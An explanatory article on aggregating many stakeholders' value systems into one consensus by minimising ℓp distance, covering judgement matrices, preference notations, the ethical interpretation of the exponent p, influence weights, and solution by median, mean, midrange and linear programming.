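# Computing a consensus value system by minimising ℓp distance

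## What a value system is and why anyone would combine several

A consensus value system is a single set of priorities that represents the differing priorities of many people, so that it can guide an AI system or a public policy. One way to find it is to write each person's priorities as numbers and compute the set of numbers closest to all of them. This method measures closeness with the ℓp distance, which has an adjustable exponent p that sets how heavily large disagreements count.

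The problem comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. A system needs definite values to act on, but people disagree about what those should be. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Gabriel (2020) argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their widely varying moral beliefs, and need not settle which moral principles are true. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) observed that most earlier research had assumed an AI system must align with a single value system, whether one person's or a whole society's. They turned Gabriel's problem into a calculation by asking how to get from many value systems to one. The stakeholders who hold these value systems may be citizens, members of a team or entire countries.

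A second reason to combine value systems comes from public policy. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) starts from participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a city's money. In Paris, which has one of the most successful schemes, 137,622 people took part in 2023, about 6.5% of the population, and some studies suggest that participants tend to be wealthier than their neighbours. Yet everyone pays for the result. A value system that represents the whole city could correct the vote, and the paper cites earlier work by Serramia and others in which budgets based on both the vote and such a value system largely satisfied voters and non-voters alike. This approach requires finding out what the non-voters value.

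Abia and colleagues compare calculating a consensus with deliberation in citizens' assemblies and similar forums. Deliberation can produce compromises that people accept voluntarily, but it is slow, it depends on recruiting participants, and different groups can reach different answers to the same question. A calculation always gives the same answer from the same inputs, but it may impose that answer on people who never agreed to it.

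### The four parts of a value system

In ordinary speech a person's values are a list of things that matter, perhaps in order. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, ask for more than that. Their value system has four parts:

1. a set of values that bear on the matter at hand, such as respect or safety;
2. a set of options, meaning the actions or policies open for choice;
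3. one party's judgement of how far each option promotes or demotes each value;
4. that party's preferences among the values.

A value system includes options because people's priorities shift with the situation. Someone who ordinarily puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic, so we can learn little about what a person wants done from a ranking without context.

A value system includes these judgements because two people can name the same value and mean different things by it. The papers give the example of funerals, where Western mourners generally wear black as a mark of respect, while in Asian cultures the respectful colour is often white. Both groups value respect, perhaps equally, but dress differently. Abia and colleagues give a starker example, in which two people both put security first, but one wants guns widely owned for self-protection and the other wants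 them strictly controlled.

This is also why the established methods for merging rankings are not enough. The Kemeny rule, for example, picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's individual rankings. It would work well enough on the preferences, but it does not use the judgements, so it would treat the two people in the gun example as agreeing perfectly.

Lera-Leri and colleagues assume that all stakeholders share the same values and options, so only their judgements and preferences need combining. This simplifies the mathematics considerably, but it also means that whoever lists the values and options decides in advance what the stakeholders can disagree about.

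### Writing judgements as numbers

A judgement matrix is a table with one row for each value and one column for each option. Each entry is between −1 and 1. It is positive if the option promotes the value and negative if the option demotes it, and its size shows how strongly. The numbers below are the "respect" rows from two mourners' matrices. They are invented, because the papers give no figures for the funeral.

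| Judgement under "respect" | Wear black | Wear white | Wear bright colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mourner from a black-dress tradition | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Mourner from a white-dress tradition | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

The scale is a convention. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 to 7 in an example about four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. Friend 2 gives the private car a 6 for power, since a driver chooses when to leave, but only a 3 for safety, because he does not think he drives well. In one of their two applications, Lera-Leri and colleagues used only 0 for "not relevant" and 1 for "relevant", and a matrix of these scores cannot record someone's view that an option harms a value.

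The 2022 version of the method, following the philosopher Chisholm, gave each stakeholder one matrix for performing an action and another for not performing it, because the two can deserve separate verdicts. For example, helping at a road accident may be praiseworthy and walking past blameworthy. The survey data contained no questions about inaction, so Lera-Leri and colleagues filled the second matrix with the first one's entries, signs reversed. The 2024 version gives each stakeholder a single matrix.

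The funeral table shows how combining judgements can go wrong. At the midpoint between the two mourners' judgements, black and white both score 0.2, a mild approval that neither mourner feels. Abia and colleagues make the same point with the gun example, where the consensus would still rank security first, but its interpretation of "security" might match nobody's. They recommend combining personal judgements only where people differ by degrees. Where people hold opposite views, they suggest, as one remedy, splitting the value in two, say into public security and private security, so that people disagree in their preferences rather than their judgements.

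### Three ways to write preferences

Preferences among values can be written in three notations, and Friend 3 from the travel example illustrates all three. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues write his preferences as value weights, one number for each value, which add up to 1. His weights are 0.5 for power, 0.2 for tradition and 0.3 for safety.

A vector of ranks records the order of the values but not the size of the gaps between them. Friend 3 puts power first, safety second and tradition third, so his ranks for power, tradition and safety are (1, 3, 2). Two values that he liked equally would share a rank. Power leads safety by 0.2 and safety leads tradition by 0.1, but each lead is one step in the ranks. A computation that subtracts ranks will therefore treat every step as the same size.

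A matrix of pairwise preferences compares the values two at a time. The entry in the row of one value and the column of another states, from 0 to 1, how strongly the stakeholder prefers the first to the second, with 0.5 for indifference. In the papers' illustration, someone prefers environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. If the entries may only be 0 or 1, the matrix carries the same information as a ranking, and Friend 3's looks like this:

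| Row preferred to column | Power | Tradition | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | – | 1 | 1 |
| Tradition | 0 | – | 0 |
| Safety | 0 | 1 | – |

The pairwise matrix is the most permissive of the notations. It can hold graded or plain preferences and leave comparisons blank. The comparisons also don't have to be consistent. A stakeholder could prefer power to safety, safety to tradition and tradition to power, which neither ranks nor value weights can express. Lera-Leri and colleagues used pairwise preferences in 2022 and added ranks in 2024.

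### Where the value systems come from

Somebody has to collect these numbers first. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides the whole process into three steps, called identification, estimation and aggregation.

Identification means finding the values that matter in the context. Psychologists and ethicists have published lists of human values, but Liscio and colleagues consider these lists too generic for practical use. A consultation on energy policy, for instance, needs values such as cost-effectiveness or preserving the landscape.

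Estimation means working out each person's value system. Asking people directly tends to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers, so Liscio and colleagues prefer to infer values from what people choose and the reasons they give. The 2024 paper gives an example using a procedure by Siebert and others, which ranks five values without asking the participant to rank them. The participant distributes 100 points over six policy options, giving 30, 40, 10 and 20 to the first four and nothing to the rest. Each value then receives the points of every option for which it is relevant, and the five totals are 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70. Values 3 and 4 are tied, but the participant mentions value 4 and never value 3 in the written reasons, so the procedure places value 4 ahead, and the ranks are (1, 2, 4, 3, 5).

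Aggregation combines the individual value systems into one for the group. The ℓp method performs this step and takes the results of the earlier steps as given, so any error in them carries into the consensus. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, whose estimated value system differs noticeably from society's. The list of values may leave out something she cares about, her values may have been estimated wrongly from her behaviour, or the aggregation itself may need to be reconsidered. The consensus alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

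*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the scheme's three steps leave out value learning, which means learning from human examples how well a decision accords with a value. For the ℓp method, this leaves open how to obtain the entries of the judgement matrix.

### Measuring how far apart two value systems are

When two people's views are lists of numbers of the same length, we can calculate the distance between them with simple arithmetic. For example, Friend 2 scored the private car (6, 3, 3) for power, tradition and safety, and Friend 3 scored it (2, 1, 3). The absolute difference between two numbers is their difference without its sign, so the friends differ by 4 on power, 2 on tradition and 0 on safety.

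A norm condenses such a list into one number, its overall size. The ℓp norm raises each absolute value to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. The ℓp distance between two lists x and y is the ℓp norm of their difference:

d_p(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|^p + |x₂ − y₂|^p + … + |x_m − y_m|^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the distance is the sum of the differences, 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. At p = 2 it is the straight-line distance, √(16 + 4 + 0) ≈ 4.47. As p grows, the largest difference accounts for more of the sum. At p = 10 the 4 contributes 1,048,576 and the 2 contributes 1,024, and the distance is about 4.0004. The limit, written p = ∞, is the largest difference, 4.

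Now add an invented Friend 5 who scores the car (4, 5, 5). He differs from Friend 2 by 2 on every value.

| Distance from Friend 2 | Friend 3 (differences 4, 2, 0) | Friend 5 (differences 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6 | 6 |
| p = 2 | 4.47 | 3.46 |
| p = 10 | 4.0004 | 2.23 |
| p = ∞ | 4 | 2 |

At p = 1 the two are equally far from Friend 2, but at every larger p Friend 3 is farther away because his disagreement is concentrated in one place. For the same reason, the choice of p matters when a whole group's value systems go into the sum.

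The exponent p has to be at least 1. Below that, the formula no longer defines a distance, because going through a third point can be shorter than going directly. With p = 0.5, the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 4, but going through (1, 0) gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2.

In *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, González-Pachón and Romero (2016) showed that three familiar principles of social choice, the study of how groups reach joint decisions, are special cases of minimising a distance with an exponent p. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar took this distance for a paper presented at a 2022 conference on multi-agent systems. Their paper was new in applying it to value systems, judgements included, and in recasting the task as a standard regression problem that existing algorithms can solve. The 2024 article in *Knowledge-Based Systems*, which has eight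 authors including Liscio, adds the estimation step and a second dataset.

As of 2026, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues knew of no other work on aggregating value systems, though this depends somewhat on what one counts. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) also lists a method based on TOPSIS, a technique that scores options by their closeness to an ideal one.

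## The distance that is minimised and what its exponent means

The ℓp distance compares one list of numbers with another, but a consensus has to be close to many lists at once. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore add up the differences over all the stakeholders, using a function that they call U_p. For the judgement matrices it is:

U_p(J) = [ Σ_i w_i Σ_j Σ_k |J_i(j, k) − J_S(j, k)|^p ]^(1/p)

J_i(j, k) is stakeholder i's judgement of option k under value j, and J_S(j, k) is the corresponding consensus judgement. The absolute difference between them is the residual. U_p is the sum over all stakeholders of the ℓp distance between their judgements and the consensus, with each stakeholder's term multiplied by their influence, w_i. Influence might be 1 for everybody, or it might reflect the population of a country. Once someone has chosen p and the influences, the minimisation finds the J_S that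 makes U_p as small as possible.

In an invented example, three equally influential stakeholders judge an option at 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4, and the two candidates for the consensus entry are 0.6 and 0.2.

| | Candidate 0.6 (residuals 0.2, 0, 1) | Candidate 0.2 (residuals 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| U_p at p = 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| U_p at p = 2 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| U_p at p = ∞ | 1 | 0.6 |

The better candidate at p = 1 is the one near the two who roughly agree, but at p = 2 and above it is the one shifted towards the dissenter. Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrated the same drift in 2024 with 25 invented individuals, most in a cluster and a few far away. The consensus is at the centre of the cluster when p = 1 and moves towards the outliers as p rises.

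### Two minimisations instead of one

The function for preferences, U_p(P), has the same form as U_p(J). It sums residuals over pairs of values if the preferences are pairwise matrices, or over single values if they are ranks. Lera-Leri and colleagues first minimise U_p(J) to find the consensus judgements, then minimise U_p(P) to find the consensus preferences.

The reason they gave in 2022 for the split is that a value system has two separate components. For a finite p, the preference and judgement sums share no variables, so minimising their total would give the same answers as minimising each separately. At p = ∞ the split matters, because ranks of five values can differ by as much as 4, while judgements between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. A joint maximum could therefore depend on the ranks alone and leave the judgements almost undetermined.

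A second advantage is that each minimisation can have its own exponent, because the same p can lean in different directions on different data. For example, ten stakeholders who each give either 0 or 1 might split six to four in favour of 0 on a judgement and nine to one in favour of 0 on a preference.

| Consensus entry | Judgement, split 6–4 | Preference, split 9–1 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0 | 0 |
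| p = 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| p = ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 2 the judgement is already close to the p = ∞ answer, while the preference is still close to the p = 1 answer. The preference reaches 0.25, halfway between the extremes, at p = 3, and the judgement reaches it at p ≈ 1.37. A similar degree of compromise in both parts would require two different exponents.

### Where the function comes from

U_p comes from two lines of work in the 1970s. Its adjustable exponent comes from the p-metric in the class of solutions for group decision problems that P. L. Yu published in 1973. W. D. Cook and L. M. Seiford's 1978 article on priority ranking is an early example of finding a group's ranking by minimising distance. González-Pachón and Romero combined the two over nearly two decades.

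González-Pachón and Romero (1999), in *Distance-based consensus methods*, proposed three models, which minimise the total disagreement, the largest disagreement, and a combination of both. In 2011 they gave the first two political names. *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* describes a conflict between the majority principle and respect for minority groups, and uses an adaptation of Yu's distances to look for compromises between them. In 2016 they named the two models after philosophers instead, calling the first Bentham's principle and the second Rawls's. The mathematics of these two models changed little from 1999 to 2016.

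The 2016 paper also has a Marxian principle, under which each person's disagreement multiplied by their influence must be the same for everyone. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave this principle out because the equations often have no solution. They chose U_p partly because earlier work had already studied its properties as a voting rule. One of these is anonymity, which means that swapping two people's opinions doesn't change the result. U_p has this property only if everyone has the same influence.

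### Is p an ethical principle?

Lera-Leri and colleagues go further than naming the two ends and call p itself the "ethical principle". They call the consensus at p = 1 utilitarian, because it maximises total welfare, and the consensus at p = ∞ egalitarian, because it is best for the worst-off member of society. The argument behind these names has five premises:

1. A consensus harms a stakeholder to the extent that it disagrees with the stakeholder's own value system.
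2. The distance between the two sets of numbers measures this harm, on a scale that is the same for everyone.
3. Minimising at p = 1 makes the total harm as small as possible, as a utilitarian would want.
4. Minimising at p = ∞ makes the harm to the worst-off person as small as possible, as Rawls would want.
5. Exponents between 1 and ∞ represent ethical principles between these two.

**Disagreement as harm.** *A general approach for computing a consensus in group decision making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2023) puts a minus sign in front of U_p, which turns distance into a negative utility. Its example is a city choosing between a car park and a bike lane. If most people drive, the car park maximises total welfare, while the bike lane helps the cyclists, who are worst off.

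But the cyclists lose out because they have nowhere safe to ride, and that is true whatever value system the city adopts. A consensus value system affects people's welfare through the decisions that follow from it. Two different consensuses may lead to the same decision, and a tiny change in a consensus may reverse a decision.

"Worst-off" also means something different in U_p than in Rawls's theory, where it refers to people with the worst prospects in life. In U_p it refers to people with unusual opinions, who may be rich, and a poor person with typical opinions counts as well off. The premise is more convincing if we take the harm to be a lack of representation, because someone may reasonably mind that the official statement of their community's values is far from their own, even if no decision changes.

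**Distance as the measure of harm.** The size of a disagreement depends on how we represent preferences. Suppose the consensus ranks power first, safety second and tradition third. One stakeholder swaps power and safety, and another reverses the whole order. If preferences are ranks, the residuals add up to 2 for the first stakeholder and 4 for the second, so a complete reversal is twice as bad as a single swap. If they are pairwise matrices of zeros and ones, the totals are 2 and 6, so it is three times as bad. At p = ∞, the pairwise matrices give both stakeholders the same distance, since the largest residual is 1 for each.

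The sum also treats all entries alike, so a disagreement over an option that nobody would choose adds as much to U_p as an equal disagreement over the leading option.

**Total harm at p = 1.** If harm does equal distance, the consensus at p = 1 has the smallest total. However, this doesn't make p = 1 the only utilitarian exponent. Taking a p-th root never changes which candidate comes out smallest, so for any finite p we can drop the root and minimise:

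Σ_i w_i Σ_j Σ_k |J_i(j, k) − J_S(j, k)|^p

For every finite p, the objective is a sum over people, and p determines how quickly each person's contribution grows with the residual. When a residual doubles, its contribution doubles at p = 1 and quadruples at p = 2. A utilitarian who believes that harm grows with the square of disagreement should choose p = 2, which still sums everyone's harm.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also describe the p = 1 consensus as the best outcome for the majority. Maximum welfare and majority opinion coincide here only because harm grows in proportion to distance, so a bare majority that agrees on an entry outweighs everyone else, however far away the others are.

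The exponent p determines how much a large disagreement counts relative to a small one. Suppose a small shift in the consensus brings it closer to one stakeholder with a residual of 0.9 and moves it away, by the same amount, from n stakeholders with residuals of 0.1. The shift reduces the ℓp distance if 9^(p − 1) > n, where 9 is the ratio of the residuals. The stakeholder with the larger residual therefore counts as much as one of the others at p = 1, nine at p = 2 and 81 at p = 3.

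We could justify such a rate by saying that large disagreements hurt people much more than small ones, and that we are adding up the hurt. Or we could say that hurt is proportional to distance, but that we have a special duty to those who are hurt most. Salas-Molina and colleagues are closer to the second view. They compare p with the parameter for a society's aversion to inequality in Atkinson's measure of economic inequality, and describe p as a degree of "utilitarian aversion".

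Both justifications lead to the same formula and the same consensus, but whoever chooses p needs different evidence for each. In principle, a survey could measure how much people mind being far from the consensus, but not how much priority the worst affected deserve.

The literature gives little guidance on choosing p. Lera-Leri and colleagues noted in 2024 that the existing study of ethical interpretations covered only p = 1 and p = ∞. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that the choice of p "may be open to debate" and that values other than 1, 2 and ∞ are hard to interpret. For example, p = 3 is clear as a statement about how fast harm grows, but it has no obvious defender as an ethical principle of its own.

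### The worst-off person and the largest residual

The sum disappears only at p = ∞, where U_p becomes the largest residual. So the Rawlsian reading has to rest on this case. Lera-Leri and colleagues define it as:

U_∞ = max over i, j, k of |J_i(j, k) − J_S(j, k)|

The maximum is taken over single entries, so it limits the largest disagreement anyone has on any one point, but not how much a person disagrees with the consensus overall. These can differ widely, as in an invented example where four stakeholders with equal influence each score an option from 1 to 7 under three values.

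| Stakeholder | Scores | Total disagreement with (4, 4, 4) | Total disagreement with (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 1, 4, 4 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4, 1, 4 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Largest single residual | | 3 | 4 |

Under each value the scores are 1, 4, 4 and 7, which are symmetrical around 4, so U_p selects (4, 4, 4) for every p from 1 to ∞ inclusive. Stakeholder A disagrees with this consensus three times as much as anyone else does, and no choice of p changes that, because A has three moderate residuals while B, C and D each have one of the same size.

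If we minimise the largest total per person instead, (5, 5, 5) is an optimal consensus, with a total of 6 for everyone. No consensus can do better, because A and B are 12 apart, so every point is at least 6 from one of them. However, the sum of all disagreement rises from 18 to 24, and B, C and D each have a residual of 4 on one value.

The general form of this alternative has two exponents. An inner exponent q combines one person's residuals into a personal total D_i, and an outer exponent p combines the personal totals:

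D_i = ( Σ_j Σ_k |J_i(j, k) − J_S(j, k)|^q )^(1/q)

V = ( Σ_i w_i D_i^p )^(1/p)

If q and p are equal, V is the same as U_p. With q = 1 and p = ∞, it gives the rule that selected (5, 5, 5). With q = 1 and p = 3, the consensus in the example is about 4.46 on every value, A's total is 7.6 and the others' totals are 4.4.

Separating the exponents shows that U_p uses one number for two different questions. The outer exponent determines how far other people's agreement can make up for one person's disagreement. The inner exponent determines how far a person's agreement on one point can make up for their disagreement on another. Salas-Molina, Pla and Vercher, who study how investors choose a portfolio in *Geometric compromise programming*, call this second effect compensability and associate p = 1 with the maximum amount of it. Someone might want full compensation within a person and none between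 people, but U_p can't express that combination.

Earlier papers use the same name for two versions of the maximum. The p = ∞ model in Linares and Romero (2002), *Aggregation of preferences in an environmental economics context*, minimises the total disagreement of the most displaced group. Salas-Molina and colleagues, restating the 2016 model of González-Pachón and Romero, define the Rawlsian case by the largest single residual, but the program they give for computing it bounds each person's total. As printed, that program adds up signed differences, so positive and negative ones cancel. This is probably a slip, since the corresponding constraint in Linares and Romero adds up absolute differences.

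Linares and Romero applied their model to electricity planning in Spain. Regulators, academics, electricity companies and environmentalists assigned weights to five criteria, including cost and radioactive waste. Minimising the sum of disagreements gave a total of 1.63, of which the environmentalists accounted for 1.13, or 69%. Minimising the largest total for any one group reduced the environmentalists' disagreement to 0.72 but raised the overall total to 2.45.

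Minimising the largest group total and minimising the largest single residual sometimes give the same consensus. A calculation from Linares and Romero's table of group preferences shows that the point halfway between the regulators and the environmentalists does both, with a largest group total of 0.72 and a largest residual of 0.35. The environmentalists' disagreement was concentrated in two criteria, cost and waste, so limiting the largest residual also limited their total. The two rules give different results when someone disagrees moderately about many things, as stakeholder A does.

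Even at the level of whole people, choosing between a sum and a maximum can change the decision. Flachs and De Smet (2026), in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, study the related problem of how much each decision maker would have to change their preferences before a given option came first for all of them. In their example, three people compare cities. Stockholm needs the least change by either measure, but the runner-up depends on which one is used.

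| City | Change needed from each person | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0, 0.3, 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Atlanta | 0.938, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.338 | 0.938 |

Hong Kong ranks second by the sum, but almost all of the effort falls on one person. Atlanta ranks second by the maximum. Flachs and De Smet recommend the sum for groups whose members are willing to give up a lot, and the maximum for groups that want everyone to contribute fairly.

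Another difficulty with any maximum is that it leaves out everyone below it. Salas-Molina and colleagues used interviews about a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden, in which seven recreationists each compared five criteria in pairs.

| Consensus | Largest residual | Average residual |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 |
| p = 2 | 4.57 | 1.20 |
| p = ∞ | 4.00 | 3.03 |
| p = 1 and p = ∞ combined | 4.00 | 1.13 |

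The last row comes from minimising the two distances together, after rescaling them so that neither dominates. Its largest residual is the same as for p = ∞ alone, and its average residual is little more than a third of the p = ∞ average. Many consensuses share the smallest possible maximum residual, and the one the solver returned at p = ∞ was much further from most opinions than it needed to be. A Rawlsian who cared only about the worst-off would not object to that consensus, but most people would prefer the last row, which is no worse for the worst-off.

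A maximum also gives a lot of power to whoever holds the most extreme view. Linares and Romero warn that at p = ∞ a single group can determine the final solution. In a large survey, this could be one person with a sincere but very unusual opinion, or one who filled in the form carelessly.

### What happens to influence as p grows

In U_p, influence multiplies a residual that has already been raised to the power p. We can move it inside the power:

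w_i |r|^p = ( w_i^(1/p) |r| )^p

So the factor that actually scales a stakeholder's residual is w_i^(1/p), and this is the form that Lera-Leri and colleagues use when they prepare the problem for a solver. The factor tends to 1 as p grows, whatever the original influence was. For a stakeholder with 100 times the influence of another, it falls quickly:

| p | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
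| Effective factor | 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.05 | 1 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues acknowledge that influence vanishes at p = ∞, and the table shows that most of it is gone well before that.

Salas-Molina and colleagues write the function with w_i^p in place of w_i, so each residual is multiplied by w_i at every exponent. At p = ∞ the function becomes the largest value of w_i |r|. The two forms can be compared on one entry where a country with influence 4 says 0 and a country with influence 1 says 1.

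| Consensus entry | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With w_i | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| With w_i^p | 0 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

At p = ∞, the two countries are equally far from the consensus with weights w_i, but with w_i^p the more influential one is still four times as close to it as the other.

The right version depends on what influence represents. If it represents population, w_i is correct, because four citizens with the same opinion add four identical terms to the sum, which equals one term multiplied by 4. With w_i^p at p = 2, they would count as 16. It then also makes sense that the weights have no effect at p = ∞, since repeating a number in a list doesn't change the list's maximum, just as Rawls's worst-off group has the same claim however many people are in it.

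The weight w_i^p fits better if influence measures how much a stakeholder has at stake, as when a region would bear most of a policy's consequences. The same disagreement is four times as harmful to someone with four times as much to lose, and a weighted maximum keeps that difference. But if influence reflects only political or economic power, the weighted maximum gives the powerful the protection that Rawls intended for the worst-off.

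## Solving the problem at p = 1, p = 2 and p = ∞

Moving influence inside the power, as w_i^(1/p), lets Lera-Leri and colleagues rewrite the search for a consensus as ℓp regression, a standard problem with ready-made software. A regression starts from a list of known numbers b and a table of known coefficients A, and looks for the unknown numbers x that bring Ax as close to b as possible:

minimise ‖Ax − b‖_p

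By their theorem, the solution x is the consensus if we build A and b as follows. We write all of stakeholder i's entries as one list, T_i. To get b, we multiply each list by w_i^(1/p) and stack the results. To get A, we do the same with one identity matrix per stakeholder. An identity matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by x gives x.

Suppose that stakeholder 1 has influence 1 and entries (0.8, −0.4), and stakeholder 2 has influence 4 and entries (0.2, 0.6). At p = 2 the factors are √1 = 1 and √4 = 2, which gives:

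| Row | A, column for x₁ | A, column for x₂ | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1, entry 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stakeholder 1, entry 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| Stakeholder 2, entry 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Stakeholder 2, entry 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

The third row of Ax − b is 2x₁ − 0.4. Its square is 4(x₁ − 0.2)², which is stakeholder 2's term for entry 1 in the sum that U_2 is built from. The other rows work the same way, which is essentially the whole proof. For a different p, only the factors change. Stakeholder 2's factor would be 4 at p = 1 and about 1.6 at p = 3.

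In 2022 Lera-Leri and colleagues proved the theorem twice, once for judgements and once for preferences. The 2024 version covers both at once, since a table of any shape can be written out as one list.

Most regressions have columns of predictors, such as age and years of schooling in a regression of wages. Here A contains no information about the stakeholders except their influence, so the regression amounts to summarising a column of numbers by one typical value.

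### One small problem for each entry

Every row of A has a single number that isn't zero, so every row involves a single unknown. For finite p we can therefore sort the terms by entry:

‖Ax − b‖_p^p = Σ_k [ Σ_i w_i |x_k − T_i[k]|^p ]

Each bracket contains only one unknown, x_k, so we can minimise the total by minimising each bracket separately.

This makes the problem much smaller. In 2022 the European survey data had 34 countries, two values and two actions, with separate judgements for doing and not doing each action. That makes 8 judgement entries per country, so A had 272 rows and 8 columns. The preferences needed a second matrix with 136 rows and 4 columns. But the judgements on not acting were the other judgements with their signs reversed, so only 4 of the 8 consensus judgements have to be computed. Two of the 4 preference entries compare a value with itself, so they are fixed, and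 the other two add up to 1, so one determines the other. That leaves five numbers to find, each from a column of 34 entries.

The split also has consequences for what a consensus can represent. If stakeholders have equal influence, we could shuffle the answers in one column among them and leave the other columns alone, and the consensus would not change. So the method does not use any information about which opinions go together. Suppose that three people judge whether each of three options respects a value, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

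| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Consensus at p = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The consensus approves all three options, and a majority supports each one, but every person thinks that one of the three fails.

### Median, mean and midrange

We can now take a single entry, on which the stakeholders have the numbers t₁, …, t_n, and look for the best x. If we raise x a little, it moves away from everyone below it and towards everyone above it. For p greater than 1, the best x is the point where these two effects balance:

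Σ w_i (x − t_i)^(p−1) over stakeholders below x = Σ w_i (t_i − x)^(p−1) over stakeholders above x

**At p = 1** the exponent p − 1 is zero, so distance from x has no effect and only influence counts. The best x is the weighted median, which has at most half of the total influence below it and at most half above it. If all stakeholders have equal influence, this is the ordinary median. A stakeholder who is already above the median can move much further up without changing it, so the p = 1 consensus is resistant to a careless or exaggerated answer.

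**At p = 2** the exponent is 1, so the total distance below x, multiplied by influence, equals the total above it. The number with this property is the weighted mean. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove the same result from the regression. Squaring the norm doesn't change where its minimum is, and it turns the problem into least squares, which has a known solution:

x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb

Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Because A is a stack of scaled identity matrices, AᵀA is the identity matrix multiplied by the sum of the influences, and multiplying by its inverse means dividing by that sum. Aᵀb is the sum of the lists T_i, each multiplied by w_i. In the two-stakeholder example, both diagonal entries of AᵀA are 5 and Aᵀb is (1.6, 2.0), so x = (0.32, 0.4).

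**At p = ∞** the aim is to minimise the largest residual. For one entry, the largest residual always belongs to the stakeholder with the smallest or the largest number. The midrange, halfway between those two numbers, is the best choice of x because moving x away from it increases the distance to one of them. The largest residual is then half the spread, where the spread is the largest number minus the smallest. With several entries, the largest residual can't be less than half the widest spread. Taking the midrange of every entry achieves this, so it is always a solution, though it may not be the only one.

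The two stakeholders in the example show how far apart the three answers can be:

| Consensus | Entry 1 (0.8 and 0.2) | Entry 2 (−0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, weighted median | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| p = 2, weighted mean | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| p = ∞, midrange | 0.5 | 0.1 |

At p = 1 stakeholder 2 has four fifths of the influence and so decides everything.

When every entry is 0 or 1 and influence is equal, the median is the majority's answer, the mean is the share of people who answered 1, and the midrange is 0.5 whenever the answers differ. For example, in a 2020 Dutch consultation on energy policy, 45.2% of the 795 participants counted leadership as relevant to the option in which the municipality takes the lead. The consensus entry is 0 at p = 1, 0.452 at p = 2 and 0.5 at p = ∞. The entry at p = ∞ would still be 0.5 if only one participant had counted leadership as relevant.

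### The two linear programs

Lera-Leri and colleagues solve the cases p = 1 and p = ∞ by linear programming. Absolute values are not linear functions, so we have to replace them with extra variables and constraints. At p = 1, the program is:

minimise Σ_i Σ_k w_i s_ik

subject to, for every stakeholder i and every entry k:

x_k − T_i[k] ≤ s_ik

T_i[k] − x_k ≤ s_ik

The unknowns are the consensus entries x_k and one variable s_ik for each number that a stakeholder supplied. The left-hand sides of the two constraints are the residual and minus the residual, so together they require s_ik to be at least the absolute value of the residual. Minimising the sum of the s_ik makes each one equal to that absolute value, and the sum is then U_1.

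At p = ∞ a single extra variable, r, takes the place of all the s_ik:

minimise r

subject to, for every stakeholder i and every entry k:

x_k − T_i[k] ≤ r

T_i[k] − x_k ≤ r

Here r is at least as large as every residual, so minimising r minimises the largest residual. This formulation leaves out influence. To include it, as Salas-Molina and colleagues do, we would multiply the left-hand sides by w_i.

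For 34 stakeholders and 8 entries, the programs have these sizes:

| | p = 1 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus entries | 8 | 8 |
| Extra variables | 272 | 1 |
| Constraints | 544 | 544 |

An ordinary laptop can solve the program for p = 1 or p = ∞ in a fraction of a second. The p = 1 program splits by entry into 8 programs, each with 35 variables and 68 constraints. At p = ∞, only 16 of the 544 constraints can affect the answer, namely those for the largest and smallest numbers in each entry.

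These three cases, as Lera-Leri and colleagues formulate them, don't need a solver. With equal influence, a spreadsheet with one row per stakeholder and one column per entry can solve them with its built-in median, average, maximum and minimum functions. Unequal influence requires only a sort and a running total for the weighted median. The papers present the regression as an efficient way to solve the problem for any p, but the efficiency matters little here because the stacked identity matrices make these cases so easy.

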